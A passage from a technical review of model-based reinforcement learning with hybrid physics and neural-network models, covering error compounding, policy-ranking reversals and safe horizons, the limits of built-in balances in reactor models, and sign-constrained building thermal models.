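Training also changes which errors matter, as the policy moves away from the original data. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained policies inside a learned model of a computer game in which two teams of five heroes attack each other's towers, then tested them in the real game. In two early runs, the policy repeatedly reached about 30 wins in 60 test games, then dropped to eight or fewer within four to six training updates. None of the quantities Kieto measured inside the model, including predicted reward, tracked these drops.

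The policy learned to avoid fights because the model overestimated the value of safe play and the reward penalised deaths. This strategy scored well in the model but lost real games. The model predicted tower falls at the correct rate on its training data, but on games played by the final policy it predicted 1.79 times as many as occurred.

The effect can be milder in a physical process. *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Benard convection* (2026) trained policies to reduce convection in a fluid heated from below, using fast learned models in place of a detailed simulation. The Nusselt number measures how much heat the convection carries, so a lower number is better. With a model fitted to random actions, the policy reached 3.31 after 200,000 interactions, and further training brought no improvement in the detailed simulation. With a model designed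 to take the policy's behaviour into account, progress was slower at first, but the policy reached 2.97 after 600,000 interactions. Both policies clearly beat the baselines, though neither matched a policy trained directly in the detailed simulation. An imperfect model can therefore produce a useful policy, but it may limit how good that policy gets.

### How one-step errors compound

During training the model runs on its own predictions, so an error at one step becomes part of the starting point for the next. Let b be the largest error the model makes in a single step, and let L be the largest factor by which one step of the true dynamics can stretch the gap between two nearby states. If the model's state is off by e_k after k steps, then

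e_{k+1} ≤ L·e_k + b.

The first term carries the old error forward and the second adds the new one. Starting from the correct state, this gives

e_k ≤ b(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves this bound for a fixed sequence of actions. The bound depends heavily on L, as *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) explains for a closely related bound. For a model whose one-step error never exceeds 0.1 kelvin, the total error over a 60-step episode stays below 1 kelvin if L is 0.9, because old errors fade. If L is 1, the errors add up to as much as 6 kelvin, and if L is 1.05, the bound reaches about 35 kelvin.

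A reactor can behave in all of these ways. The concentration error from a constant error in the rate, for instance, levels off in a continuous tank but keeps growing in a batch tank, as the previous section showed. Temperature can make matters worse, because the extra heat from a faster reaction competes with the flow and the cooling water, which pull the temperature back. With the concentration fixed, the energy balance implies that a temperature error grows when

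J·∂r/∂T > F/V + κ.

With the constants from the previous section, the left side roughly doubles between 325 and 335 kelvin. The same model's errors may therefore shrink when the tank is cool and grow when it is hot, and rewarding a policy for converting more A favors running the tank hot.

Better equations reduce b, but not necessarily L. *SJEPA* (2026) derives a similar bound for models that combine symbolic equations with a neural network, and notes that even a compact, accurate law can let errors accumulate. Some of that growth may reflect the plant itself, because a faithful model of a plant that amplifies small differences must amplify them too.

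Model errors can have a large effect on reward. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared a learned model of the video game Pong with the real game. On average, the model overpredicted the score by 0.6 points after 100 steps and by 23.9 after 2,000. The errors consistently favoured the player, so they didn't cancel out.

In 14 runs with a gap after 100 steps, Li and colleagues corrected the outcome by replacing an average of only 2.7 of the model's predicted transitions with real ones. When they instead chose the transitions with the largest errors in the predicted image, they needed 6.0 replacements. In a separate test, they blacked out the screen at 15 moments, and only two of the blackouts affected the final score. One of them led to a lost point 64 steps later. An engineer who looks only for the largest prediction errors could easily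 miss the ones that change the outcome.

Planning over a short horizon leaves less time for errors to grow. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) uses a predictive controller that looks only three steps ahead in a learned model before planning again from a new observation, whereas a simulated training episode can run for 60 steps without correction.

### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

Researchers usually define model exploitation by how much the model overestimates a policy's return, as *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) does. But an overestimate is harmful only when it puts policies in the wrong order. If a model overestimates every policy's return by ten points, training in it still selects the right one.

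Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, base their definition on that order. Let J_P(π) be the expected return of policy π on the plant, and J_M(π) its expected return in the model. The plant and the model are exploitable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

J_P(π) > J_P(π′) and J_M(π′) > J_M(π).

That is, π′ looks better than π in the model even though π is better on the plant. The same kind of reversal occurred between operating points in the vinyl acetate study from the first section, where the model put the optimum in the wrong place.

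Such reversals are more likely when a model overestimates weak policies more than strong ones. *GroundedDream* (2026) compared several versions of a robot policy in learned models and in a simulator. Two of the models overestimated success throughout, most of all for the weaker versions. This narrowed the apparent differences between good and bad policies, so a smaller additional error could reverse their order.

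Under this definition, a single reversed pair makes the plant and model exploitable, even if no training run would ever find it.

### Why reversals almost always exist

The main theorem of Bhamidipaty and colleagues leaves only two ways to avoid reversals entirely. Either the plant or the model is trivial, meaning that every policy earns the same return in it, or the two are equivalent, meaning that all policies rank in the same order in both. Every other pair is exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open subset. Here a policy assigns a probability to each action in each state, and a set contains an open subset if it includes at least one policy together with every policy whose probabilities are sufficiently close to it.

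The proof compares gradients of the return, each of which gives the direction of policy change that raises the return fastest. If the plant's and the model's gradients point in different directions, some change to the policy raises the return in the model and lowers it on the plant. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities, the plant's gradient is (1, 0) and the model's is (0, 1). Lowering the first probability and raising the second by the same small amount then raises the return in the model and lowers it on the plant. A small step in that direction gives π′, and a small step in the opposite direction gives π.

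To avoid a reversal, the gradients would have to point the same way at every policy in the open subset where neither is zero. With finitely many states and actions, the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so its behaviour in one small region determines its behaviour everywhere. Bhamidipaty and colleagues use this to show that if the gradients agree throughout the open subset, the plant and model must rank all policies identically. That would make them equivalent, which the theorem rules out.

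The theorem still applies when only good policies are considered, meaning all policies whose return is within a fixed margin of the best, however small the margin. It also applies to the set of nearly deterministic policies, but it doesn't cover a short list of candidate policies. A model might rank every policy on such a list correctly, but Bhamidipaty and colleagues found no general condition that guarantees this.

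For hybrid models, the theorem means that physical equations alone can't rule out exploitation. A model with exact balances and a slightly wrong reaction rate will almost always rank some pair of policies incorrectly. The difference between the two policies may be trivial, though, so the practical concern is how large the reversals can be.

### The safe horizon

Bhamidipaty and colleagues set a threshold, ε, for the size of the reversal. They call the plant and model ε-exploitable if π beats π′ by more than ε on the plant and π′ beats π by more than ε in the model.

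The maximum size of a reversal depends on the model's accuracy and on how far ahead the policy looks. Total variation distance measures the model's error. For a given state and action, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the plant and the model assign to each possible next state. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the plant and model share no possible next state. δ is the largest such distance over all states and actions. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, is roughly the number of future steps whose rewards count. It is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

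For rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the plant and model cannot be ε-exploitable as long as the effective horizon is no longer than the safe horizon

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

The formula comes from a limit on how far a single policy's return can differ between plant and model. With h for the effective horizon, that limit is

B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

A reversal larger than ε requires the model to overestimate π′ relative to π by more than 2ε. Each policy can contribute at most B to this error, so such a reversal can occur only if B exceeds ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives H.

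For ε = 1, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A model with δ = 0.01 has a safe horizon of 11 steps. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to δ = 0.0001, lengthens the safe horizon only about ninefold, to 101 steps.

A small example shows why the horizon matters so much. Suppose a plant earns a reward of 1 at every step while it runs and nothing after it trips, with no restart. Valve setting A never trips it, and setting B trips it with 1% probability at each step. The model mixes up the two settings. With an effective horizon of 11, always using A returns 11 on the plant and always using B returns 10. The model swaps these returns, so the reversal is exactly 1. With an effective horizon of 101, A returns 101 but B returns only 50.5. The model is as accurate as before, but choosing the wrong setting now loses half the return. Bhamidipaty and colleagues use a plant of this form to prove that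 the formula can't be improved without further assumptions.

A fixed ε becomes a stricter standard as the horizon grows, because a return of 1 is a smaller share of the total. If the engineer instead tolerates reversals of up to 10% of the largest possible return (B = 0.1h), the safe horizon is about 12 steps for δ = 0.01 and about 1,112 for δ = 0.0001. By this measure, the safe horizon grows almost in proportion to accuracy.

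The formula covers the worst case, and actual reversals can be much smaller. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared the two for small examples with three states, an effective horizon of 10 and therefore a largest possible return of 10:

| Largest one-step distance δ | Reversal the bound allows | Largest actual reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 5.58 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 8.52 | 4.35 |
| 0.81 | 8.79 | 0.66 |

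The least accurate model had a much smaller reversal than the one with δ = 0.64. Errors matter when they change the order of the policies, and the size of the largest error is a poor indicator of whether they do.

### Applying the bound to plant models

An engineer can't calculate δ from the model's average error on test data. Suppose a model covers 1,000 combinations of state and action, predicts 999 of them perfectly and gets the last one completely wrong. Its average distance is 0.001, but δ is 1, and for ε = 1 the safe horizon is only two steps. Test data from the plant's normal operation might never include the bad combination, but a policy could earn high reward from it in the model and return to it repeatedly.

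This bound has a more basic problem for most plant simulators, which are deterministic and return a single next state. If the plant moves to 330.00 kelvin and the model predicts 330.01, the total variation distance is 1, the same as if the model had predicted 400 kelvin. The bound therefore doesn't distinguish an excellent deterministic simulator from a useless one. It becomes more informative with random variation. If both temperatures had normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 kelvin, the distance for the 0.01-kelvin error would fall to about 0.008. Even then, the theorems cover only finite sets of states and actions, whereas a reactor's temperature, concentration and cooling setting vary continuously.

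Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, give a bound that suits deterministic plants better, because it measures errors as distances between states. When the reward formula is known exactly, as it usually is in a training environment, their result becomes

|J_P(π) − J_M(π)| ≤ γ·L_r·(1 + L_π)·d / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ·L_f·(1 + L_π))].

Here d is the largest distance between the predicted and true next states. L_f, L_r and L_π measure how sharply the dynamics, the reward and the policy respond to changes in their inputs. An error of 0.01 kelvin now counts far less than one of 70 kelvin.

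The bound applies only if γ·L_f·(1 + L_π) is less than 1, which is hard for a controller to meet. With γ = 0.99 and L_f = 0.9, the policy can change its action by at most about 0.12 units per unit change in the state. The units depend on how the engineer scales the variables, but a policy that reacts strongly to disturbances could easily exceed this limit. The bound is also loose. It held in all 525 simulated cases that Timor and colleagues tested, but the median bound was about 29 times the actual difference in return on one benchmark and 286 times on the other. It shows which properties of a model and policy make exploitation worse, but it is a poor estimate of how much reward a particular policy will lose.

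Both bounds take the worst error over all possible states and actions, including many that a policy would never visit. Frauenknecht and colleagues use a version that counts only the region in which training uses the model. A large prediction error at 500 kelvin then does no harm if no simulated run goes near that temperature. Within the region that training uses, the main concern is scarce data. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) notes that exploitation is essentially unavoidable but in practice is concentrated where the model is uncertain because it had little data. An engineer can either improve the predictions there, which is the purpose of built-in physics, or keep the policy away from those areas.

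## Which impossible predictions does built-in physics remove, and which errors remain?

A physical equation in a model rules out only the predictions that contradict it. It can remove physically impossible predictions, such as a negative concentration or a temperature rise with no source of heat. It does much less to remove plausible but wrong predictions, which obey physical laws but don't match the plant. A policy can earn false reward from both kinds. The reactor example is simple enough to show which errors remain.

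### What the balances settle in advance

In the serial hybrid, as shown earlier, adding J times the mass balance to the energy balance cancels the learned rate. Let z = T + J·C, which is the temperature the tank would reach if all the A in it reacted at once. With the cooling off, the combined balance is

dz/dt = (F/V)(z_f − z), where z_f = T_f + J·C_f.

Whatever the network returns, z moves towards z_f at a speed that depends only on the flow. At steady state z equals z_f, which gives

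T = T_f + J(C_f − C).

For example, if the feed is at 300 kelvin and contains 1 mole of A per litre, and J is 200 kelvin for each mole per litre, then z_f is 500 kelvin. If the tank starts full of feed, z stays at 500 kelvin, so T = 500 − 200·C at every moment. The network's output determines how fast the reactor moves along this line and where on it the reactor settles, but cannot move the reactor off the line.

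A purely data-driven model's predictions don't have to stay on this line. It could predict a concentration of 0.5 and a temperature of 450 kelvin, although reacting half the A can warm the feed by only 100 kelvin, to 400. A policy trained to produce a hot outlet stream would then be rewarded for 50 kelvin that the real plant can't deliver. A parallel hybrid can make the same mistake because it corrects C and T separately, but the serial hybrid can't.

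If C never becomes negative, the line also limits the temperature to 500 kelvin, which it reaches when C is zero.

### A loophole below zero

The balances do not enforce that last condition. Let F/V be 0.1 per minute, so that the feed supplies at most 0.1 moles of A per litre per minute to an empty tank. Suppose also that the plant's records cover concentrations from 0.3 to 0.8. A curve fitted to those records has no particular reason to pass through zero at C = 0, and the network might return a rate of 0.11 at every low concentration. The model then consumes A faster than the feed replaces it. C falls through zero and settles where supply and consumption match:

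0.1·(1 − C) = 0.11, so C = −0.1 moles per litre.

At 110% conversion, the temperature is 300 + 200 × 1.1 = 520 kelvin. Both balances hold exactly, but the model produces 1.1 moles of B from every mole of A in the feed. A policy rewarded for producing B would find this operating point and act to stay there.

(In a continuous tank the false rate has to exceed the supply from the feed before this happens. In a batch tank, which has no feed, any positive rate at C = 0 is enough.)

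Clipping negative concentrations to zero hides the problem. If the software resets C to zero but leaves the rate at 0.11, the energy balance still gives a tank temperature of 520 kelvin and the model still produces 1.1 moles of B. Clipping also breaks the mass balance, which held before.

It is better to use the form of the rate that keeps C from going negative, introduced in the section on building the model. With an exponential as the positive factor, it becomes

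r = C·exp(N_θ(C, T)),

where N_θ is the network's raw output, which can be any number. The ceiling of 500 kelvin now holds, and the form gives a floor as well. Because r is never negative, the reaction can't run backwards and absorb heat, so a tank that starts full of feed never drops below 300 kelvin. None of this forces the rate to be proportional to C, since N_θ can itself vary with C.

Tracking the logarithm of the concentration, as Almanasreh and colleagues do, also stops the solver from overshooting zero. Dividing the mass balance by C gives the equation for it:

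d(ln C)/dt = (F/V)(C_f/C − 1) − exp(N_θ).

The price is that the feed term becomes very large when C is small, and the solver may then need short steps.

### Reactions that stop at equilibrium

Many reactions also run in reverse, and they stop making progress once product and raw material reach a certain ratio. Let C_B be the concentration of B and K(T) the ratio of B to A at equilibrium, which thermodynamic data often supply. A rate that respects the equilibrium is

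r = (C − C_B/K(T))·exp(N_θ(C, C_B, T)).

The bracket is zero at equilibrium, positive when there is too much A and negative when there is too much B. The network sets the reaction's speed but not its direction. Neither concentration can become negative, because the reaction always produces whichever substance has run out.

The equilibrium limit can greatly lower the highest possible steady temperature. Suppose K is 1 at 400 kelvin, so equal amounts of A and B are in equilibrium. On the line from the energy balance, half the A has reacted at that same temperature. To run hotter, the tank would have to convert more than half the A, but K falls as the temperature rises in a reaction that gives off heat, so equilibrium allows less than half. The highest possible steady temperature is therefore 400 kelvin rather than 500, for any network.

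### Errors that break no law

Suppose the cooling is turned back on and holds the tank at 310 kelvin. With the irreversible rate, the fraction of A that reacts at steady state is k/(k + F/V), where k is exp(N_θ). If the true k at this temperature is 0.025 per minute, but the network, trained on no data below 320 kelvin, returns 0.1, the plant converts 20% of the feed and the model converts 50%. In the model, every mole of B still comes from a mole of A, the heat released matches the amount reacted, and all concentrations are positive. A policy rewarded for producing B and penalized for heating the feed would learn to run the tank cold, then make less than half the expected product on the plant.

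The physics keeps predicted conversion from going above 100%, which is an advantage over a model with no such limit. But the model can still predict 50% when the true conversion is 20%, and that error is large enough to make a policy learn the wrong actions.

The balances also miss errors in how A splits between two reactions. Suppose some of the A turns into a by-product D, and the network predicts the fraction of reacted A that becomes B. The mass balances hold for any fraction between 0 and 1, and so does the energy balance if the two reactions give off the same heat. If each mole of B earns 1, each mole of D costs 1 to dispose of, and 80% of the reacted A really becomes B, then each mole reacted is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the network predicts 95%, the value in the model is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. When this error occurs in only one part of the operating range, training will push the policy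 toward that part.

Dake and colleagues simulated a vinyl acetate plant with this structure. Ethylene reacts with acetic acid and oxygen to make vinyl acetate, but some of the ethylene burns to carbon dioxide instead. The hybrid model had exact mass balances and the ideal gas law, with one network for each of the two reaction rates.

The test conditions favoured the models. The data covered the whole range over which the optimiser later searched, so the models did not have to extrapolate, and most of the hybrid models trained on noise-free measurements. For each training method, the team fitted 20 pairs of networks from different random starting weights. The pairs trained on concentrations predicted new concentrations with an error of about 2%, and all 20 gave almost the same predictions. An engineer who checked only the accuracy and agreement of these predictions would have missed that the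 reaction rates inside the models were visibly off. These are the hybrid models that lost up to about 30% of the profit.

Two further experiments help locate the cause. Dake and colleagues trained the same networks directly on the true reaction rates, which aren't measured in any real plant. Those models found the plant's optimum with negligible loss, so the networks were flexible enough and the data rich enough to find it. The team then started ordinary training on concentrations from these weights. The weights moved away from their starting values, and the resulting models only occasionally came close to the best profit. Evidently, many different pairs of rates reproduce the concentrations almost equally well, so fitting the concentrations alone doesn't single out the pair that predicts profit correctly.

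Small errors can remove much of this plant's profit because its margin is thin. Profit at the optimum was 7.4% of revenue, which the team describes as typical of commodity chemicals. Losing 30% of that profit amounts to only about 2% of revenue, roughly the size of the prediction error. A process with higher margins, or a policy that only has to hold a temperature, might be less affected by the same rates.

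For comparison, a conventional rate formula with nine constants was fitted to about 0.25% of the data with 1% noise added, and it lost only 1.3% of the profit. But this formula had the same form as the one that generated the data, and engineers seldom know the right form. The experiment still suggests that correct knowledge about the rate is more useful than further checks on the balances around it.

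### What each rule forbids

The common rules compare as follows, assuming that the model enforces each one as a hard constraint:

| Built-in rule | What it forbids | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Mass balance | Matter appearing or vanishing overall | A wrong rate, a wrong split between product and by-product, negative amounts |
| Energy balance | A temperature change with no matching heat | A wrong rate with the heat to match |
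| Non-negativity | Less than none of a substance | Any positive amount, however wrong |
| Equilibrium | A reaction running past its equilibrium | Reaching equilibrium much too fast or too slowly |
| Sign of the response to control | Heating that cools, or cooling that heats | A response far too weak or too strong |

Each independent balance removes one direction in which a prediction can be wrong and leaves the others unconstrained. *Embedding Linear Equality Constraints in Probabilistic Neural Networks for Dynamic Modelling* (2026) describes a network that predicts the next state of a batch reactor, given as three concentrations and a temperature, in which A turns into B and B into C. In the reactor's equations, each A yields two B and each B yields one C, so the sum 2c_A + c_B + c_C can't change during the batch. Holding that sum constant from step to step leaves three of the four numbers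 free. A model could still underestimate how fast B turns into the unwanted C, or predict the wrong temperature.

Each balance a network must satisfy narrows the errors it can still make. *Picard-KKT-hPINN* (2025) presents a network for a methanol reactor that exactly satisfies an energy balance and a balance for each of four chemical elements. The carbon balance holds whether carbon leaves the reactor as methanol or unreacted, so it does not determine how much methanol forms. In *PL-KKT-hPINN* (2026), the constraints come close to determining the predictions. Its network for a stirred tank with a reversible reaction satisfies the total mass balance and the balance for species A, including the rate law. The developers left out the balance for species B because adding it would have fixed the answer completely, leaving the network nothing to learn.

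Only the last row of the table concerns how a prediction changes when the action changes, which is what a policy relies on to choose between actions. As a next step for their own models, Dake and colleagues suggest a similar rule that would require the learned rates to rise or fall consistently with inputs such as temperature, but they did not test it. The most detailed tests of such a rule come from studies of buildings.

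### Networks that respond in the right direction

A heated room is a little like the stirred tank. It stores heat, loses some to its surroundings and receives more from a controlled source. In *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021) split the room temperature T into two parts, D and E, which the model updates side by side:

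D_{k+1} = D_k + f(D_k, x_k)

E_{k+1} = E_k + a·u_k − b(T_k − T_out) − c(T_k − T_next)

T_{k+1} = D_{k+1} + E_{k+1}.

Here f is a recurrent neural network, a type designed for sequences, and x_k contains the sunshine and the time. The heating power is u_k, which is negative for cooling. T_out is the outdoor temperature and T_next the temperature of the neighbouring room. D starts at the measured room temperature and E at zero. Training fits the constants a, b and c together with the network. (Cooling has its own constant in place of a.)

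Adding the first two lines gives

T_{k+1} = (1 − b − c)·T_k + f(D_k, x_k) + a·u_k + b·T_out + c·T_next.

The guarantee follows from what f does not receive. Because neither D nor x depends on the heating, an extra unit of heating power raises the next temperature by a, and the temperature j steps later by

a(1 − b − c)^(j−1).

This is positive if a, b and c are positive and b + c is less than 1, whatever the network has learned. With 15-minute steps and b + c equal to 0.002, for example, about 83% of the initial effect would remain after a day. By the same argument, warmer weather or a warmer neighbouring room always warms the room. This is not guaranteed for sunshine, because its effect goes through the network.

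Di Natale and colleagues tested the model on a bedroom in a Swiss research building, using more than three years of data. Its average error was 0.88°C when predicting three days ahead, against 1.48°C for a simple grey-box model of the room's thermal resistance and heat capacity. The grey-box model was more accurate one hour ahead, with an error of 0.19°C against 0.31°C. An ordinary recurrent network fitted the training data more closely than the constrained model but did worse on the validation data. It also sometimes predicted a warmer room with the cooling on than with the heating on.

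The constants needed sensible starting values because unrealistic ones could give much poorer models. The team chose them by rules of thumb, such as full heating power warming the room by 1°C in two hours. The constants stayed positive, although nothing in that version forced them to. A follow-up by Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2022), *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks*, writes each constant as its starting value times an exponential, which keeps it positive in the same way as the reactor's rate.

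The follow-up also makes a much fuller comparison. It covers the two bedrooms and the living room between them, with more than 750 three-day predictions. These are the average errors for the best training run of each model:

| Model | Correct sign guaranteed? | Average error (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear grey-box model | Yes | 1.79 |
| Grey-box model plus a network that receives the heating power | No | 1.79 |
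| Grey-box model plus a network that does not receive it | Yes | 1.50 |
| Linear data-driven model with filtering | No | 1.35 |
| Recurrent network | No | 1.27 |
| Recurrent network trained with a penalty for wrong signs | No | 1.37 |
| Physically consistent networks, three versions | Yes | 1.17 to 1.25 |

Guaranteeing the right signs did not reduce accuracy here. The most direct comparison is between the two corrected grey-box models, because they share the same base. Hiding the heating power and the temperatures from the correcting network provided the guarantee and also reduced the error.

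Di Natale and colleagues weighted the penalty heavily, but it failed to reduce the proportion of responses with the wrong sign. They checked more than two million individual responses in the trained network and found that this proportion was no lower than in the ordinary network, while responses of both signs had shrunk towards zero. They tried only one weight, and another might have worked better. However, shrinking every response is an easy way to reduce a penalty on wrong ones, and it leaves a policy with a model in which its actions have almost no effect.

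Neither recurrent network responded much to heating or cooling, although both fit the data well. The team suspects that the networks could predict the temperature from the weather alone. The sun strongly affects the apartment's temperature through its glass east front, and every controller used over the years had kept the rooms comfortable by reacting to the weather in much the same way, so the relationship between weather and temperature in the records already included the effect of the usual heating.

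The linear grey-box model had the correct signs by construction, which ruled out the impossible prediction. But it, too, predicted that heating would have hardly any effect, which is plausible but wrong. A policy trained in it to save energy would gain little by heating the room.

The accuracy figures come from only one apartment, and they overstate every network's accuracy because the team used the same validation data to choose when to stop training each one. More importantly, the records can't show how the rooms would have responded to heating that nobody applied, so the predicted size of that response remained untested.

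### Testing the size of the response

Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2022) used the physically consistent network as a training environment in *Near-optimal Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Data for Zone Temperature Control*, because a policy could otherwise learn spurious behaviour. The review *Physics-informed machine learning for building performance simulation* (2025) cites later work by others that applies the idea to predictive control of a tropical office building and to energy planning for groups of buildings.

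Another way to fix the sign is to pass the control input through a network whose weights are all positive, so that a larger input always gives a larger output. *Modularized Neural Network Incorporating Physical Priors for Smart Building Control* (2024) uses this method and notes that it fails with a common type of neuron that returns zero for any negative input. Heating and cooling would then both produce outputs of zero or more, so the model could not cool the room. *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a later model of an office in Syracuse, New York, that also had no wrong-sign responses, but the paper notes that a model can pass this test and still respond unrealistically.

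To test the size, someone has to know the true effect of an action. Wang (2026), in *ThermoForce*, obtained it from a detailed building simulator by running pairs of simulations that differed only in the thermostat schedule. The difference in temperature within each pair is then entirely due to the control. Wang's model resembles the Swiss one. A general-purpose forecasting network predicts the temperature without control, and a small second component adds the accumulated effect of heating or cooling, F:

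F_{t+1} = a·F_t + g·m(x_t)·u_t.

The constant g has a fixed sign, positive for heating and negative for cooling. A small network sets the factor m between 0.25 and 1.75, which limits how much the current conditions can strengthen or weaken the response.

Wang compared this model with a grey-box model fitted to ordinary operating data. In simulations of cold weather in Chicago, the grey-box model predicted temperature slightly better, with an error of 0.76 kelvin against 0.82. But its error in predicting the effect of a control change was almost twice as large, at 1.36 kelvin against 0.75. In simulations of hot weather in Phoenix, the grey-box model predicted the correct direction of the effect only 1% of the time, against 95% for Wang's model. This is probably because thermostats cool most when rooms are hottest, so cooling and high temperatures occur together in ordinary records. The grey-box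 model included the right heat flows, but nothing fixed the sign of its cooling constant.

The guarantee accounts for only part of the improvement. In Phoenix, a version of Wang's model with no restriction on g got the direction right 96% of the time, and its error in the size of the effect was 0.33 kelvin, compared with 0.25 with the restriction. In Chicago the two versions performed almost identically. Both used the separate component for control and one to three days of deliberate experiments to fit it. Some of those experiments were again pairs of runs in identical weather, which are possible in a simulator but not in a real building.

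A model with guaranteed signs can still be wrong about direction, as Wang's was 15% of the time in Chicago, because the guarantee applies only to one change with everything else held fixed. If one schedule heats more in the morning and less in the afternoon than another, the evening temperature could be higher or lower, depending on how strong each effect is and how quickly it fades. Training a policy involves comparing whole schedules like these, so the model must get the sizes of the effects right as well as their signs.

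### When the built-in physics is wrong

A rule that holds for a room may also be false for a reactor. Apart from any reaction by the thermostat, extra heat never makes a room cooler later, but it can make a batch reactor cooler. A burst of warm water early in the batch speeds up the reaction and uses up A sooner, so less A remains to give off heat later, and the tank may then be cooler than it would have been without the burst. A hard constraint copied from the building models would rule out this correct prediction. It is safer to require only that exp(N_θ), the speed of the reaction at a given composition, rise with temperature, and to let the balances determine how the whole tank responds. Even this constraint would be wrong for a catalyst that stops working when it gets too hot.

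More often, the built-in physics was once correct but is now out of date. The reactor example assumes that the heat-transfer constant κ never changes, but in a real plant κ falls as deposits build up on the cooling surface. Suppose the model uses 0.3 per minute and the true value has dropped to 0.2. Suppose also that F/V is 0.1 per minute, the water is at 310 kelvin, and the tank stays at 340 kelvin and converts half the feed, so the true reaction rate is 0.05 moles per litre per minute.

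If only the temperature is measured, the rate has to come from the energy balance. The model removes too much heat, so fitting makes up the difference with extra reaction:

r_fitted = r + (0.3 − 0.2)(T − T_c)/J = 0.05 + 0.1 × 30/200 = 0.065.

The fitted model reproduces the recorded temperature exactly but overestimates the reaction rate by 30%, so it predicts a conversion of 65% instead of 50%. Measuring the concentration would reveal the error, because the mass balance gives a rate of 0.05 and no single rate can fit both the temperature and the concentration.

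If the engineer instead fitted the network while the surface was still clean, the learned rate is correct, but the model has more cooling power than the fouled plant. As the previous section showed, a temperature disturbance at fixed concentration grows when J·∂r/∂T exceeds F/V + κ. This threshold is 0.4 per minute in the model and 0.3 on the plant. At an operating point where J·∂r/∂T is 0.35, a disturbance of 1 kelvin shrinks to about 0.4 kelvin after 20 minutes in the model, but on the plant it grows to about 2.7 kelvin. A policy could settle at this point because it is productive and looks stable, and the model would still satisfy all its balances.

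Refitting κ regularly helps, and so does varying it between training episodes so that the policy can't depend on one value. κ can also be learned, but this means using the data to separate two unknowns that both affect the temperature. Soft constraints don't avoid the problem. Di Natale and colleagues chose not to penalise departures from a physics-based model of the rooms, partly because an inaccurate model could make the network's predictions less accurate.

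Leaving out a mechanism is a worse error than getting a constant wrong. Suppose B decomposes above 420 kelvin and releases more heat. With the cooling off, the real tank could then exceed the 500-kelvin ceiling. The hybrid model can't predict this with any setting of its weights, even if the records include such an event. A data-driven model could at least learn it from those records.

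## Do hybrid models predict better outside their data?

There is a good argument that hybrid models should predict better outside their data. In a serial hybrid, only the learned component gets its functional form from data, so only its inputs have to stay within the recorded range. In the reactor example, those inputs are the concentration C and the temperature T. The flow rate, the feed and the cooling water affect the tank only through the balances. The model can therefore extrapolate to a new flow rate without the network having to extrapolate, as long as C and T stay within the recorded range.

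Suppose the rate is k·C, with k equal to 0.1 per minute at 335 kelvin, and the feed contains 1 mole of A per litre. The plant has always run with F/V at 0.1 per minute, and its records cover concentrations from 0.3 to 0.8. If the cooling holds the tank at 335 kelvin, the steady concentration is

C = (F/V) / (F/V + k),

which is 0.5 at the usual flow. Tripling the flow raises it to 0.75. The records still cover that value, so the network can supply the right rate and the balances account for the new flow. A one-step predictor would need the flow as an extra input, and because the flow never varied in the data, fitting could not determine its effect.

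The argument fails if the new flow pushes C or T outside the data. At six times the usual flow, C would be 0.86, and the network would have to extrapolate. Even when C and T are each within their recorded ranges, the combination can be new. A plant that always runs steadily with the same flow and feed has only one concentration at each temperature, so its records trace a curve on a plot of C against T. Any new flow moves the reactor off that curve. Data from start-ups and disturbances fill in the area around it, provided the engineer doesn't discard them as abnormal.

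A less visible failure occurs when the rate depends on something the network doesn't receive. Suppose the product B slows the reaction, so that the true rate is k·C/(1 + C_B), with concentrations in moles per litre. While the feed contains 1 mole of A per litre, C_B settles at 1 − C whatever the flow. A network that receives only C and T can therefore learn the rate perfectly, and the model would predict steady operation correctly at new flows. If the feed then changes to 1.5 moles per litre, a tank with C at 0.5 contains 1 mole of B per litre instead of 0.5. The true rate falls to 0.25k, but the network still returns 0.33k, a third too high.

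Schweidtmann and colleagues point out that the limits also depend on where the network is placed in the model. In their formula from the first section, the model can extrapolate in x₃ because theory supplies its effect. If theory instead combines x₁ and x₂ into a single quantity g, and the network receives g, then x₁ and x₂ can both take new values as long as g stays within its tested range. For a tank, g might be V/F, the average time the liquid spends inside. A tank twice as large with twice the flow would give the network the same input.

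### Early claims and tests

The claim that hybrid models extrapolate better is as old as the field. Psichogios and Ungar (1992), in *A hybrid neural network-first principles approach to process modeling*, modelled a fed-batch bioreactor, a vessel in which cells grow while operators gradually add food. Material balances described the vessel, and a small neural network estimated the process parameters that were unmeasured and hard to derive from theory. They reported that the hybrid interpolated and extrapolated much more accurately than a standard neural network and needed significantly fewer training examples. When no prior model of the unmeasured parameters existed, the hybrid also estimated them better than two established methods, an extended Kalman filter and nonlinear optimisation.

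Thompson and Kramer's *Modeling chemical processes using prior knowledge and neural networks* (1994) relies on a different mechanism, in which a simple process model controls the prediction in regions without training data. Their example was a fed-batch penicillin fermentation with sparse, noisy data. The simple model roughly predicted the cell mass and the product, a network compensated for its inaccuracy, and mass balances acted as constraints. Thompson and Kramer, too, reported more reliable extrapolation than with a network alone, and from less data.

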